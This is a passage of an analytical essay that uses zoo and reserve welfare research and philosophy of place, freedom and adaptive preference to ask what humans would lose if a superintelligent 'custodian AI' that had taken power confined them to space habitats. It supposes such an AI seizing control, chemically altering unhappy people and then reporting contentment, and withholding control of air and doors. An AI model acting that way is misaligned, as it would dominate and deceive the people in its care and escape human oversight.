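Born Free, a charity that wants zoos to stop keeping elephants, disputes the comparison. Lewis, in *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, points out on its behalf that the Kenyan figures include elephants that people killed. In the earlier Amboseli figures, such killings lowered the median by 20 years. Lewis adds that African female calves and Asian calves of both sexes are still less likely to survive their first year in zoos. *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship* probably gives the fairest verdict, that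 zoo elephants now survive better than some populations outside zoos and worse than others. A custodian AI could prevent killing wherever people lived, so the right comparison for spared humans is with elephants that nobody hunts.

Other species have gained more. In four species of marine mammal, females in zoos and aquariums now live 1.65 to 3.55 times as long as wild ones, according to *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions*. Before 1990, most of these species survived no better in zoos than in the wild, so keepers took decades to learn how to look after them. King penguins live to a median age of about 21 in zoos and 13.5 in the wild. But *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* reports that chemical marks on the DNA of zoo penguins show faster ageing, so an easy life may age an animal's body faster even while it keeps the animal alive.

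### Animals that pace

An animal can live a long time and still be in distress. Polar bears have consistently survived better in zoos than in the wild, but zoo bears that pace spend a median of 52% of their observed time walking the same path repeatedly. This behaviour may begin as an attempt to escape.

In 2003 Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason, who also worked on the elephant study, investigated why some carnivores cope with captivity and others don't. They compared 35 species using published reports on about 300 captive animals, according to Science News' *Carnivores in Captivity*. In captivity, species that range widely in the wild paced more and lost more of their young. Scientific American reported that a typical polar bear enclosure was one-millionth the size of the animal's smallest natural range.

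*Stereotypic route-tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range sizes* (Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues, 2016) repeated the work with more data and stricter standards. It confirmed the link between range and pacing but not the link between range and infant deaths. It also tested whether more intelligent species cope worse, using skull volume as a rough measure of intelligence, and found no effect. This is only mildly reassuring about humans, because the differences in intelligence between bears, cats and weasels are small compared with the gap between them and humans.

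How an animal uses its range now seems to matter more than the size of the range. In *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023) divided the distance each species travels in a day by the circumference of its yearly range, treated as a circle. Red foxes score 1.17 because they travel more than that circumference every day. Wolves score 0.08 and giant pandas 0.04 because they use one part of their range for a while and then move on.

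Among 19 species, this ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in how much time the animals that paced spent pacing, or 44% without the polar bear, an extreme case. Range size alone accounted for 18%, and the distance an animal walks each day made no difference. Roaming species also lost more of their young, though this link was weaker. Giant pandas have a typical range of only 7.6 square kilometres, so a species can be a roamer without needing much land.

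Bandeli and her colleagues suggest that roaming carnivores in captivity may miss choosing when to leave and where to settle, seeing new surroundings, or having problems to solve. They expect extra space alone to help little. Nobody has yet tested which of the three losses matters most. If it is the choice of where to live, a custodian AI would help people more by linking habitats, as in Janhunen's Ceres design, and letting people move between them than by enlarging each habitat.

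Bears are a poor guide to people, but monkeys and apes should be a better one. Kroshko and colleagues cite a study of zoo primates in which species that travel farther each day tended to pace more, whatever the size of their range. This suggests that primates need travel itself, an explanation Bandeli's group ruled out for carnivores. Planning for humans using either result alone would be unwise.

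### From enclosures to reserves

Zoo research can't easily show how much space animals need, because all the enclosures are small. The review *Continuing challenges of elephant captivity* describes a study of 68 North American zoos in which the size of an elephant exhibit did not predict pacing or obesity. The largest exhibit was under 16,000 square metres, and an elephant can usually cover all of a 10,000-square-metre enclosure in less than an hour, so the exhibits may all have been too small for differences in size to matter. In an experiment with two elephants, a more varied yard got them to forage more, but their repetitive behaviour fell sharply only when the yard was also large.

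Two scientists cited in the review recommend about a square kilometre. Multiplying each habitat design's space per person by its population shows how the designs compare.

| Place | Area |
|---|---|
| Janhunen's dumbbell for 200 people | 0.012 km² |
| Largest elephant exhibit in the North American study | 0.016 km² |
| Stanford ring | 0.67 km² |
| Recommended elephant enclosure | about 1 km² |
| One of Janhunen's Ceres cylinders | 113 km² |
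| O'Neill's largest pair of cylinders | 640 km² |
| Small fenced lion reserves in South Africa | under 1,000 km² |

People are much smaller than elephants and can make good use of a building with ten floors, so the areas aren't equivalent. Still, the small dumbbell is on the scale of a zoo enclosure, and the Ceres and O'Neill cylinders are on the scale of a game reserve.

Unlike zoo lions, lions in a fenced reserve can hunt and hold territory. The fence also keeps out some of the people who would kill them. *Considerations on effort, precision and accuracy for long-term monitoring of African lions* cites an estimate that up to half of unfenced lion populations may decline to near extinction. But young lions inside a fence can't leave to find territory elsewhere, so their numbers climb and relatives breed. *The genetic tale of a recovering lion population* reports that a population in Zimbabwe's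 Savé Valley has grown from about 15 lions to more than 200 and has lost genetic variety.

South African managers limit inbreeding by managing the lions in their small reserves as one population. *Assessing the Social Cohesion of a Translocated Pride of White Lions* reports that they moved about 800 lions between reserves from 1990 to 2013. *Fenced and Fragmented* reports that the lions in these reserves, taken together, are about as genetically varied as those in the much larger Kruger National Park. A habitat for 200 people would need similar exchanges, since most residents would be related within a few generations, but people could arrange these themselves by travelling and marrying outside their habitat.

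Managers find it harder to limit numbers. *Borrowing from Peter to pay Paul* warns that if they remove or castrate a dominant male lion, rivals take over and kill cubs, though giving females contraception may work better. Some managers also use contraception on elephants. *How Immunocontraception Can Contribute to Elephant Management in Small, Enclosed Reserves* notes that smaller reserves need more intervention.

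Zoos have the same problem because their animals live so long. In *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos*, Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues (2026) studied 774 mammal populations in Europe and North America between 1970 and 2023. Old animals were filling the available space, so keepers had prevented births with contraception, castration or separation of the sexes. By 2023, the share of females breeding was falling in 49% of the surviving North American populations and 68% of the European ones. Another 15% in North America and 7% in Europe had no breeding females. The researchers say that zoos that allow more births must find more space, send animals elsewhere or kill some.

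The same calculation would apply to a habitat of fixed size. In a steady population, the number of births each year equals the population divided by life expectancy. A Stanford ring with 10,000 residents who live to 80 has room for 125 births a year. If the AI's medicine raised life expectancy to 800, the ring would have room for 12 or 13. Unlike a zoo, the AI could build another ring, so births would have to fall only if it refused. People on Earth would have more time before they reached such a limit, and many populations already have too few children to replace themselves.

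### Where the analogy fails

Tidière and colleagues ask whether zoo animals experience an enclosure as a smaller range, a loss of choice, or simply a safe place. Because animals cannot say what is wrong, researchers have spent two decades working out what bothers captive carnivores, and have changed their explanation in that time. People could tell a custodian AI what was wrong on the first day, and it could fix many problems before they did lasting harm.

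People can also do for themselves much of what reserve managers do for lions. They can agree on how many children to have, settle disputes, and decide who moves where. A habitat whose residents handled these matters themselves would need far less intervention than a reserve of the same size. Evidence from the First Nations communities with the most control over their own affairs suggests that the residents would be better off too. People can also tolerate confinement when they accept the reason for it, as they do in quarantine.

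The same abilities could make confinement worse. A bear that paces probably doesn't know that its cubs will live in the same enclosure, but a human parent would. Zoos don't need to separate elephants to stop them organising, but people can organise against their keeper, and a nervous AI might respond by taking away the institutions that made the place bearable.

People's accounts of their lives would also become less reliable if the AI altered their minds. Zoos already do this to animals in a small way. Bandeli and colleagues write that once an animal has begun to pace, keepers find the habit hard to stop without drugs such as fluoxetine (Prozac). The drug can reduce the pacing without any change to the enclosure. An AI could do the same to unhappy people far more precisely, and then truthfully report that hardly anyone in its care wanted to leave.

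## Philosophical arguments and surveys on place, freedom and meaning

Suppose a custodian AI built habitats as safe, green and roomy as Earth, moved people there humanely and did not tamper with their minds. Several philosophers have given reasons to think people would still lose something, though most were not writing about AI.

### An equal substitute

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. One of his examples is a fine statue that someone destroys to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks that anyone who does this happily values the first statue only for its beauty, when they should also care about the statue itself.

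Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book of that name, puts the bias into a formula. Let x be the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight that x gets for already being there. Replacing it makes sense only if

y − x > Δ(x)

Cohen's bias toward keeping valuable things that already exist implies that people should stay on Earth if a habitat would be exactly as good. He didn't think the bias was absolute, so a much better habitat could still justify a move. Nobody has worked out how much better it would have to be to justify leaving a planet.

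Cohen also defended conservatism on the grounds that people value some things because of their own relationship to them, as they do a family home, and that they should accept some things as given instead of reshaping everything to suit themselves. These arguments apply differently to different plans. If the AI moved everyone out but left the planet alone, the main loss would be people's own ties to Earth. If it put a roof over one region and let the rest overheat, the people inside might not have to move, but most of what Cohen wanted to protect would be gone.

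Bader objects that a replacement, once it exists, is also an existing valuable thing and should get extra weight of its own. Once people had settled in a habitat, Cohen's reasoning would therefore protect it against a plan to move everyone back to an equally good Earth. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) makes a similar point about restoration. He thinks that if a valuable forgery had replaced a lost book by Aristotle, people would have reason to swap it for the original, but Cohen's principle gives them none. Cohen's argument thus supports keeping people on Earth much more strongly than it supports bringing them back.

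Nebel also doubts that respect for a thing always requires keeping it. Suppose someone treasures a dress because Princess Diana wore it, and loses it while acquiring another that she also wore. It isn't obvious that the owner has much to regret. This example weakens Cohen's general principle more than it weakens the case for Earth, because the second dress has the same link to Diana as the first. A habitat could match Earth's forests and safety, but it couldn't be the place where humans evolved or where anyone's great-grandparents lived.

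Philosophers who share Cohen's intuition disagree about why we have reason to preserve things. Samuel Scheffler thinks the reason depends on people valuing the thing, in which case the reason to keep Earth could disappear with the last people who cared about it. Nebel thinks it comes from concern for things that can fare well or badly. He is inclined to include ecosystems, so a forest would have a claim to protection even if the people in the habitats didn't care about it.

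O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that Cohen's examples don't support his principle over ordinary theories of value, and proposes a cleaner test. In one imaginary history, a valuable thing has always existed until someone destroys it. In the other, it first appears at that moment and then lasts forever. Anyone who prefers the second history cares about more than how long the thing exists. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024), Quigley accepts that some people have this preference but thinks it is too weak and abstract to explain the feelings Cohen described.

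Quigley's own explanation is psychological. People grow attached to the things in their lives, even things of no special value, and breaking an attachment hurts. A sceptic could take this to mean that love of Earth is mere familiarity, but Quigley replies that the tendency is still worth having. Someone who would leave a spouse for a slightly better one has misunderstood marriage, and someone who is always ready to make such trades will never be content.

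This is a good defence of people who don't want to move, but it doesn't protect Earth for long. On Quigley's account, the reason to conserve a lost thing fades after it has gone, as attachment does. The people the AI moved would have a strong complaint, but their grandchildren might be as attached to the habitat as their grandparents were to Earth.

### A world nobody designed

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt objects to leaving Earth for a different reason. She begins with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and is struck that a newspaper welcomed it as a step towards escaping imprisonment on Earth. People had long called the body a prison, but she thinks nobody had thought of the planet that way. She writes that Earth may be the only place in the universe where humans can move and breathe "without effort and without artifice."

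Arendt calls emigration to another planet the most radical change imaginable in the human condition, because people would have to live under conditions they had made themselves. She divides human activity into labour, which keeps bodies alive; work, which builds lasting things; and action, which people begin together through speech and deeds. She says none of these would still make sense away from Earth, and neither would thought as people know it.

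That is a very strong claim, and Arendt offers little support for it. Residents of the Stanford ring could presumably still cook dinner, build a table and argue at a town meeting. She also accepts that the emigrants would still be human, and says that people on Earth are always creating some of their own conditions. Someone who lives on the thirtieth floor in Hong Kong and works in an air-conditioned office already lives somewhat like the emigrants she describes.

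Her argument needs another change to fit spared humans, because the custodian AI, rather than the humans, would have made their surroundings. A child born in a habitat would find its hills and streams already there, just as a child on Earth does, so the distinction between what people make and what they receive can't explain the loss. The habitat differs from Earth in that the AI would have chosen where to put each hill, for reasons that might or might not include the child's interests.

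People would understand misfortune differently in a habitat where an AI controlled the weather. On Earth there is nobody to forgive for a drought, but in a habitat a drought would be either a decision or a mistake. Residents could reasonably ask the AI why it had allowed one, and could suspect a purpose behind anything that went wrong. They would also have the AI to thank for good weather, and could tire of feeling grateful.

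Markell's *The Outdoor Condition* (2024) gives the best account of what people might miss. Markell writes about the sealed, air-conditioned spaces that will become more common as the climate warms, using Arendt's contrast between being indoors and outdoors. A designer can plan an interior as a whole, encouraging some movements and meetings and discouraging others. Such a plan is much harder to impose outdoors, so people there are more open to surprise, and they can also stand under a sky that "was not made for us."

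An AI could build surprise into a habitat by letting storms form at random and leaving some valleys to grow wild. It would still have to limit how violent the storms could get, since a real hurricane might break the hull. Residents could look out of windows at stars that nobody had arranged. These measures would help. Markell himself says that some interiors feel spacious and permissive, and that outdoor places can be threatening.

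People left on Earth might also live in a partly artificial environment. An AI that filtered the infrared out of sunlight, replaced it with heat from factories and adjusted the rainfall would be running the planet like a greenhouse. Markell points out that parks which seem untouched already depend on human management, and often on the expulsion of people who lived there. The more the AI manages Earth's climate, the less Arendt's argument favours staying, although the forests and seas would still contain much that nobody had designed.

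Much of what nobody designed is terrible. In *Existential Conservatism*, McPherson defends an appreciative attitude to the world as people find it, but a parent who has lost a child to malaria may reasonably prefer a world that someone had improved. Bader asks whether a bias towards existing good things should come with a bias against existing bad ones, a question he says Cohen never addresses. People probably have reason both to value an undesigned world and to remove mosquitoes from it, which an AI could do on Earth.

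Arendt also feared that automation would produce a society of labourers without labour, freed from the only activity that still gave them a purpose. A custodian AI that supplied everything would create this problem on Earth as well as in space habitats.

### Who controls the doors and the air

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, argues that people can be unfree even if nobody ever stops them from doing anything. On his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could otherwise make. Interference is arbitrary if the people subject to it can't control it. For example, a horse may wander wherever it likes, but only because its rider allows it.

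Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a well-meaning superintelligent AI, which might ask people what they want and do it. A government that listens to its citizens can leave them free, but only because they can contest its decisions and ultimately overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow therefore thinks they would be its pets, and expects them to work hard to please it. Even a guarantee that it would never want to hurt them wouldn't make them free, since they would still depend on what it wanted.

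This argument doesn't favour Earth over a habitat if freedom is all or nothing. A custodian AI could seal off a city, stop every ship or poison the atmosphere, so people in their own homes on Earth would also be at its mercy. They would be no freer than people in a habitat, even if they couldn't see a wall.

But domination comes in degrees, as Luck (2024) notes in *Freedom, AI and God*, drawing on Pettit's work. The degree depends on how many choices a power can reach and how easy it is to use. In a habitat, the AI could keep someone from visiting the next valley by leaving a door shut, whereas on open grassland it would have to send machines to catch them. The extra effort would be tiny for a superintelligence, so the difference is real but small.

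The supply of air makes a larger difference. Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, has argued since the 2000s that settlements in space will tend towards tyranny. No government on Earth controls the air people breathe, but in a space settlement someone has to produce the oxygen, and nobody can walk away to find more. Whoever runs the machinery can threaten everyone else, and can also justify surveillance and obedience on grounds of safety, because one careless or angry person could kill everybody.

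Cockell proposes guarding against this danger with many independent oxygen producers and settlements divided into sections that can survive alone. This design could stop one group of residents from controlling another. It would do little against a custodian AI that could switch off all the producers at once, but it would protect people if the AI broke down, lost a war or stopped paying attention.

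Pettit's definition doesn't cover that last danger, because a neglected machine can stop without anyone interfering. The danger is still one of the best reasons to prefer Earth. If the AI disappeared, people on a working Earth could still breathe, and many could grow food. People in a habitat would have to run it themselves or die. A custodian AI could reduce the risk by teaching residents to operate everything, but it might be unwilling to teach captives how the airlocks work.

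Luck questions whether domination is always bad. He says that if Sparrow is right, people should also hope that God doesn't exist, since God could interfere whenever he liked. Luck then asks readers to imagine a decadent future humanity attacking every other civilisation in the galaxy. An AI could stop them only if it had the power to overrule people. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must have some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of intimacy and care. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while still allowing a good agent to step in when it is right to do so.

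Luck's argument works only for an agent of the right kind, and he says he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be one. If an AI seized power against its developers' intentions, that is a reason to doubt that it is the right kind of agent. Parents also expect their power over their children to end. The comparison with parents would be much closer if the custodian AI planned to give humans control of the doors, the machinery and eventually the decisions, which it could begin doing on Earth or in a habitat.

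### When contentment is weak evidence

Residents might say after a few years that they were happy. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster explains in *Sour Grapes* (1983) why such reports can mislead. He takes the title from Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. People often stop wanting what they can't have without noticing, a process philosophers call adaptive preference formation. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

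In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, Indian health officials surveyed people near Calcutta. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows there were usually worse off. The economist Amartya Sen cites the survey to argue that people in lasting hardship learn to take pleasure in small things and expect little, so asking them how satisfied they are conceals how badly they live.

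Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, describes in *Women and Human Development* (2000) women near Mahabubnagar, in southern India, who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but showed no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to ask for more. She concludes that people should judge a society by what its members are actually able to do and be, which she calls their capabilities. Her list of ten includes bodily health, moving freely from place to place, living in relation to animals and plants, and some control over one's political and material surroundings.

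A green, roomy habitat could do well on most of that list. It could give people better health than many have now, and enough woods and birds to satisfy the requirement about nature. It would fail on free movement if the AI kept the exits closed. People would lack political control both in a habitat and on Earth, unless the AI actually gave up some of its power.

This approach is weak because it can be used to dismiss anyone's happiness. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has made this objection about disability. Many disabled people say their lives are good, and outsiders who call this an adaptive preference may be refusing to believe them. Residents who liked their habitat would have the same complaint against an Earth-born philosopher who told them they were deceived. People who refuse to leave Earth have also adapted to where they live, so their preference is open to the same doubt.

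Elster suggests a test for such cases. If someone wants to stay and is free to stay or leave, necessity can't have produced the wish to stay. A custodian AI could apply this test by keeping Earth habitable and letting residents visit or move back. If most of them returned to the habitat after a year on Earth, that would be strong evidence that their contentment there didn't come from a lack of choice. An AI that had dismantled the planet could not run the test, so it could not know whether its residents were happy or had given up hope of returning.

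### What people say in surveys

Philosophers' arguments about what people would miss depend partly on what people care about, which surveys can help measure. The most relevant surveys concern a thought experiment Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank, and expected most people to refuse it. He inferred that people care about more than how life feels from the inside.

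In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that, by mistake, they had already spent their whole lives in such a machine. They could stay connected or go back to reality. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when they were told nothing about their real life. The share was 13% when they were told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when they were told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

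If people cared above all about reality, most would have chosen it in the first and third versions. De Brigard concluded that people were mainly reluctant to leave the life they knew, whether or not it was real, a tendency known as status quo bias. In a further version, De Brigard told students that their real life was nothing like the one they had experienced, and the share who wanted to stay connected rose to 59%. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain the refusals Nozick expected.

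Each version had only 24 students, so the results for the version that said nothing about one's real life and the version that made one a millionaire in Monaco differed by a single person. Basil Smith also pointed out that anyone who unplugs may lose all their friends and family, and his own experiments suggested that this accounts for some of the apparent attachment to the status quo. If so, the results are encouraging for an AI that moves communities together, because people would keep much of what they refuse to give up.

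Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, tried to remove the bias towards the familiar instead of reversing it. In his final version, students advised a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, with most of his best experiences in the machine. The share of students favouring reality was 40 percentage points lower than the 84% in Nozick's original version. Removing the familiar starting point accounted for 12 of those points, so familiarity explains less than a third of the difference. Clearer instructions accounted for 16 points and choosing for a stranger for the other 12.

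Some philosophers reply that trained judgments deserve more weight than students' answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* covers this objection. Expertise in thought experiments probably doesn't help much in predicting how it feels to leave home, though. A habitat's trees, neighbours and dangers would also be real, unlike the machine's, and this is the difference that mattered most to Nozick. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether life in a habitat would be good. But they suggest that many people would refuse to leave Earth even for something much better, and that people already settled in a habitat might just as stubbornly refuse to go back.

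Researchers who study place attachment ask people about real homes. In 2010, the Canadian psychologists Leila Scannell and Robert Gifford proposed that researchers ask who is attached, how the attachment works and what the person is attached to, which may be the community, the physical setting or both. In a later study, they asked 97 Canadians to describe places that mattered to them and what they gained from those places. The answers fell into 13 groups, including belonging, relaxation, freedom and connection to nature. Memories came up most often.

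An AI could reproduce most of those benefits in a habitat, but memories are tied to a particular place. A copy of someone's street would remind them of their childhood, but also that it was a copy. The study can't show how much this would hurt, because participants chose which places to talk about and could generally still visit them. It also leaves out people who have no such attachment or who were eager to leave home.

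People can also lose a home without moving. The Australian philosopher Glenn Albrecht coined the word "solastalgia" in 2003 for the distress people feel when their home changes for the worse. He had in mind the Upper Hunter Valley in New South Wales, where open-cut coal mines had replaced much of the farmland. He and his colleagues then surveyed about 200 people, some living near the mines and others in a quieter farming district. They asked respondents whether they agreed, for example, that they missed the peace and quiet they once enjoyed there. Those near the mines reported more distress.

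This suggests that an AI that left spared humans at home but dimmed the sun, emptied the sea of fish and built factories to the horizon might cause them as much grief as one that moved them. The survey is limited evidence, because people already angry about the mines may have been more likely to reply, and dust and noise would upset anyone, whether or not they loved the valley. The residents could also move away, as some people near mines do.

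Polls about space are mostly about trips. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked 2,541 American adults whether they would want to orbit Earth in a spacecraft, and 42% said they definitely or probably would. Of those, 29% said they mainly wanted to see Earth from space. When Pew asked more than 10,000 American adults in 2023, 35% were interested. In 2019 YouGov asked British adults whether they would go to the Moon if their safe return were guaranteed; 48% said no and 43% said yes.

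These answers are about holidays, and people who would enjoy a week in orbit may not want to raise children there. Some of the reluctant Americans might also change their minds if the habitat were better, because many of them mentioned fear, health or expense. The closest thing to a test of permanent emigration came in 2013, when the Dutch company Mars One invited people to apply for a one-way trip to Mars. It announced more than 200,000 applicants, but only a few thousand completed the application and paid the fee. The company went bankrupt in 2019 without launching anyone.

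Even those few thousand were volunteers. No poll has asked people how they would feel if an AI sent them to a habitat, with everyone they knew, and then took Earth apart. The answers might not be reliable, because people are poor at predicting how long they will stay upset by a change they have never experienced, and nobody has experienced this one.

### People born in the habitat

After about a century, almost everyone in the habitats would have been born there. The harm of the move could outlast the people who moved, even though most of those born later would probably love the place they grew up in.

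Ethicists have discussed this problem in connection with worldships, spacecraft so slow that several generations live and die on the way to another star. Schwartz (2018), in *Worldship Ethics*, argues that such voyages risk wrongfully exploiting the "shipborn", who must spend their whole lives aboard. He thinks nobody should launch a worldship unless it can give the shipborn a range of personal freedoms, including freedom in education, choice of job, and control over whether to have children.

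A worldship needs engineers and can't carry many more people than its designers planned for, so its crew would be under constant pressure to train certain children for certain jobs and to limit births. A custodian AI would need no human crew and could add habitats, which would remove most of that pressure. If it still restricted what residents learned or how many children they had, it couldn't claim, as a ship's captain might, that the restrictions were necessary.

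It is unclear whether the move could harm people born in the habitat. If the AI had left everyone on Earth, different couples would have met and had different children. The people born in the habitat exist only because of the move, so it didn't make them worse off if their lives are worth living. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Schwartz's idea of exploitation offers a way around it, because someone can treat a person unfairly without making them worse off. For example, a factory owner who saves a drowning man and then pays him half the normal wage for life has still wronged him.

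Nobody on Earth chose their birthplace either, and until 1961 gravity kept everyone on the planet. On Pettit's view this was not domination, because only an agent can dominate people. A woman born in a habitat who couldn't leave because of the vacuum outside would be in roughly the same position as people on Earth before 1961. If she couldn't leave because the AI refused to lend her a ship, she would have a complaint even if she had never wanted to go anywhere.

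In *What do we need to ask before settling space?* (2021), Schwartz, Wells-Jensen and colleagues call for a "humanitarian review" of plans for space settlements, which would take cultural and ethical questions seriously before anyone leaves. People facing a custodian AI could hardly insist on such a review. But an AI that cared about people born in habitats could teach them honestly about Earth, raise them in full gravity so that their bodies could cope with living there, and let them visit. Some would probably find Earth dirty, unpredictable and far too large, and return to their habitats. Others might want to stay, and the AI could let them if Earth still existed.
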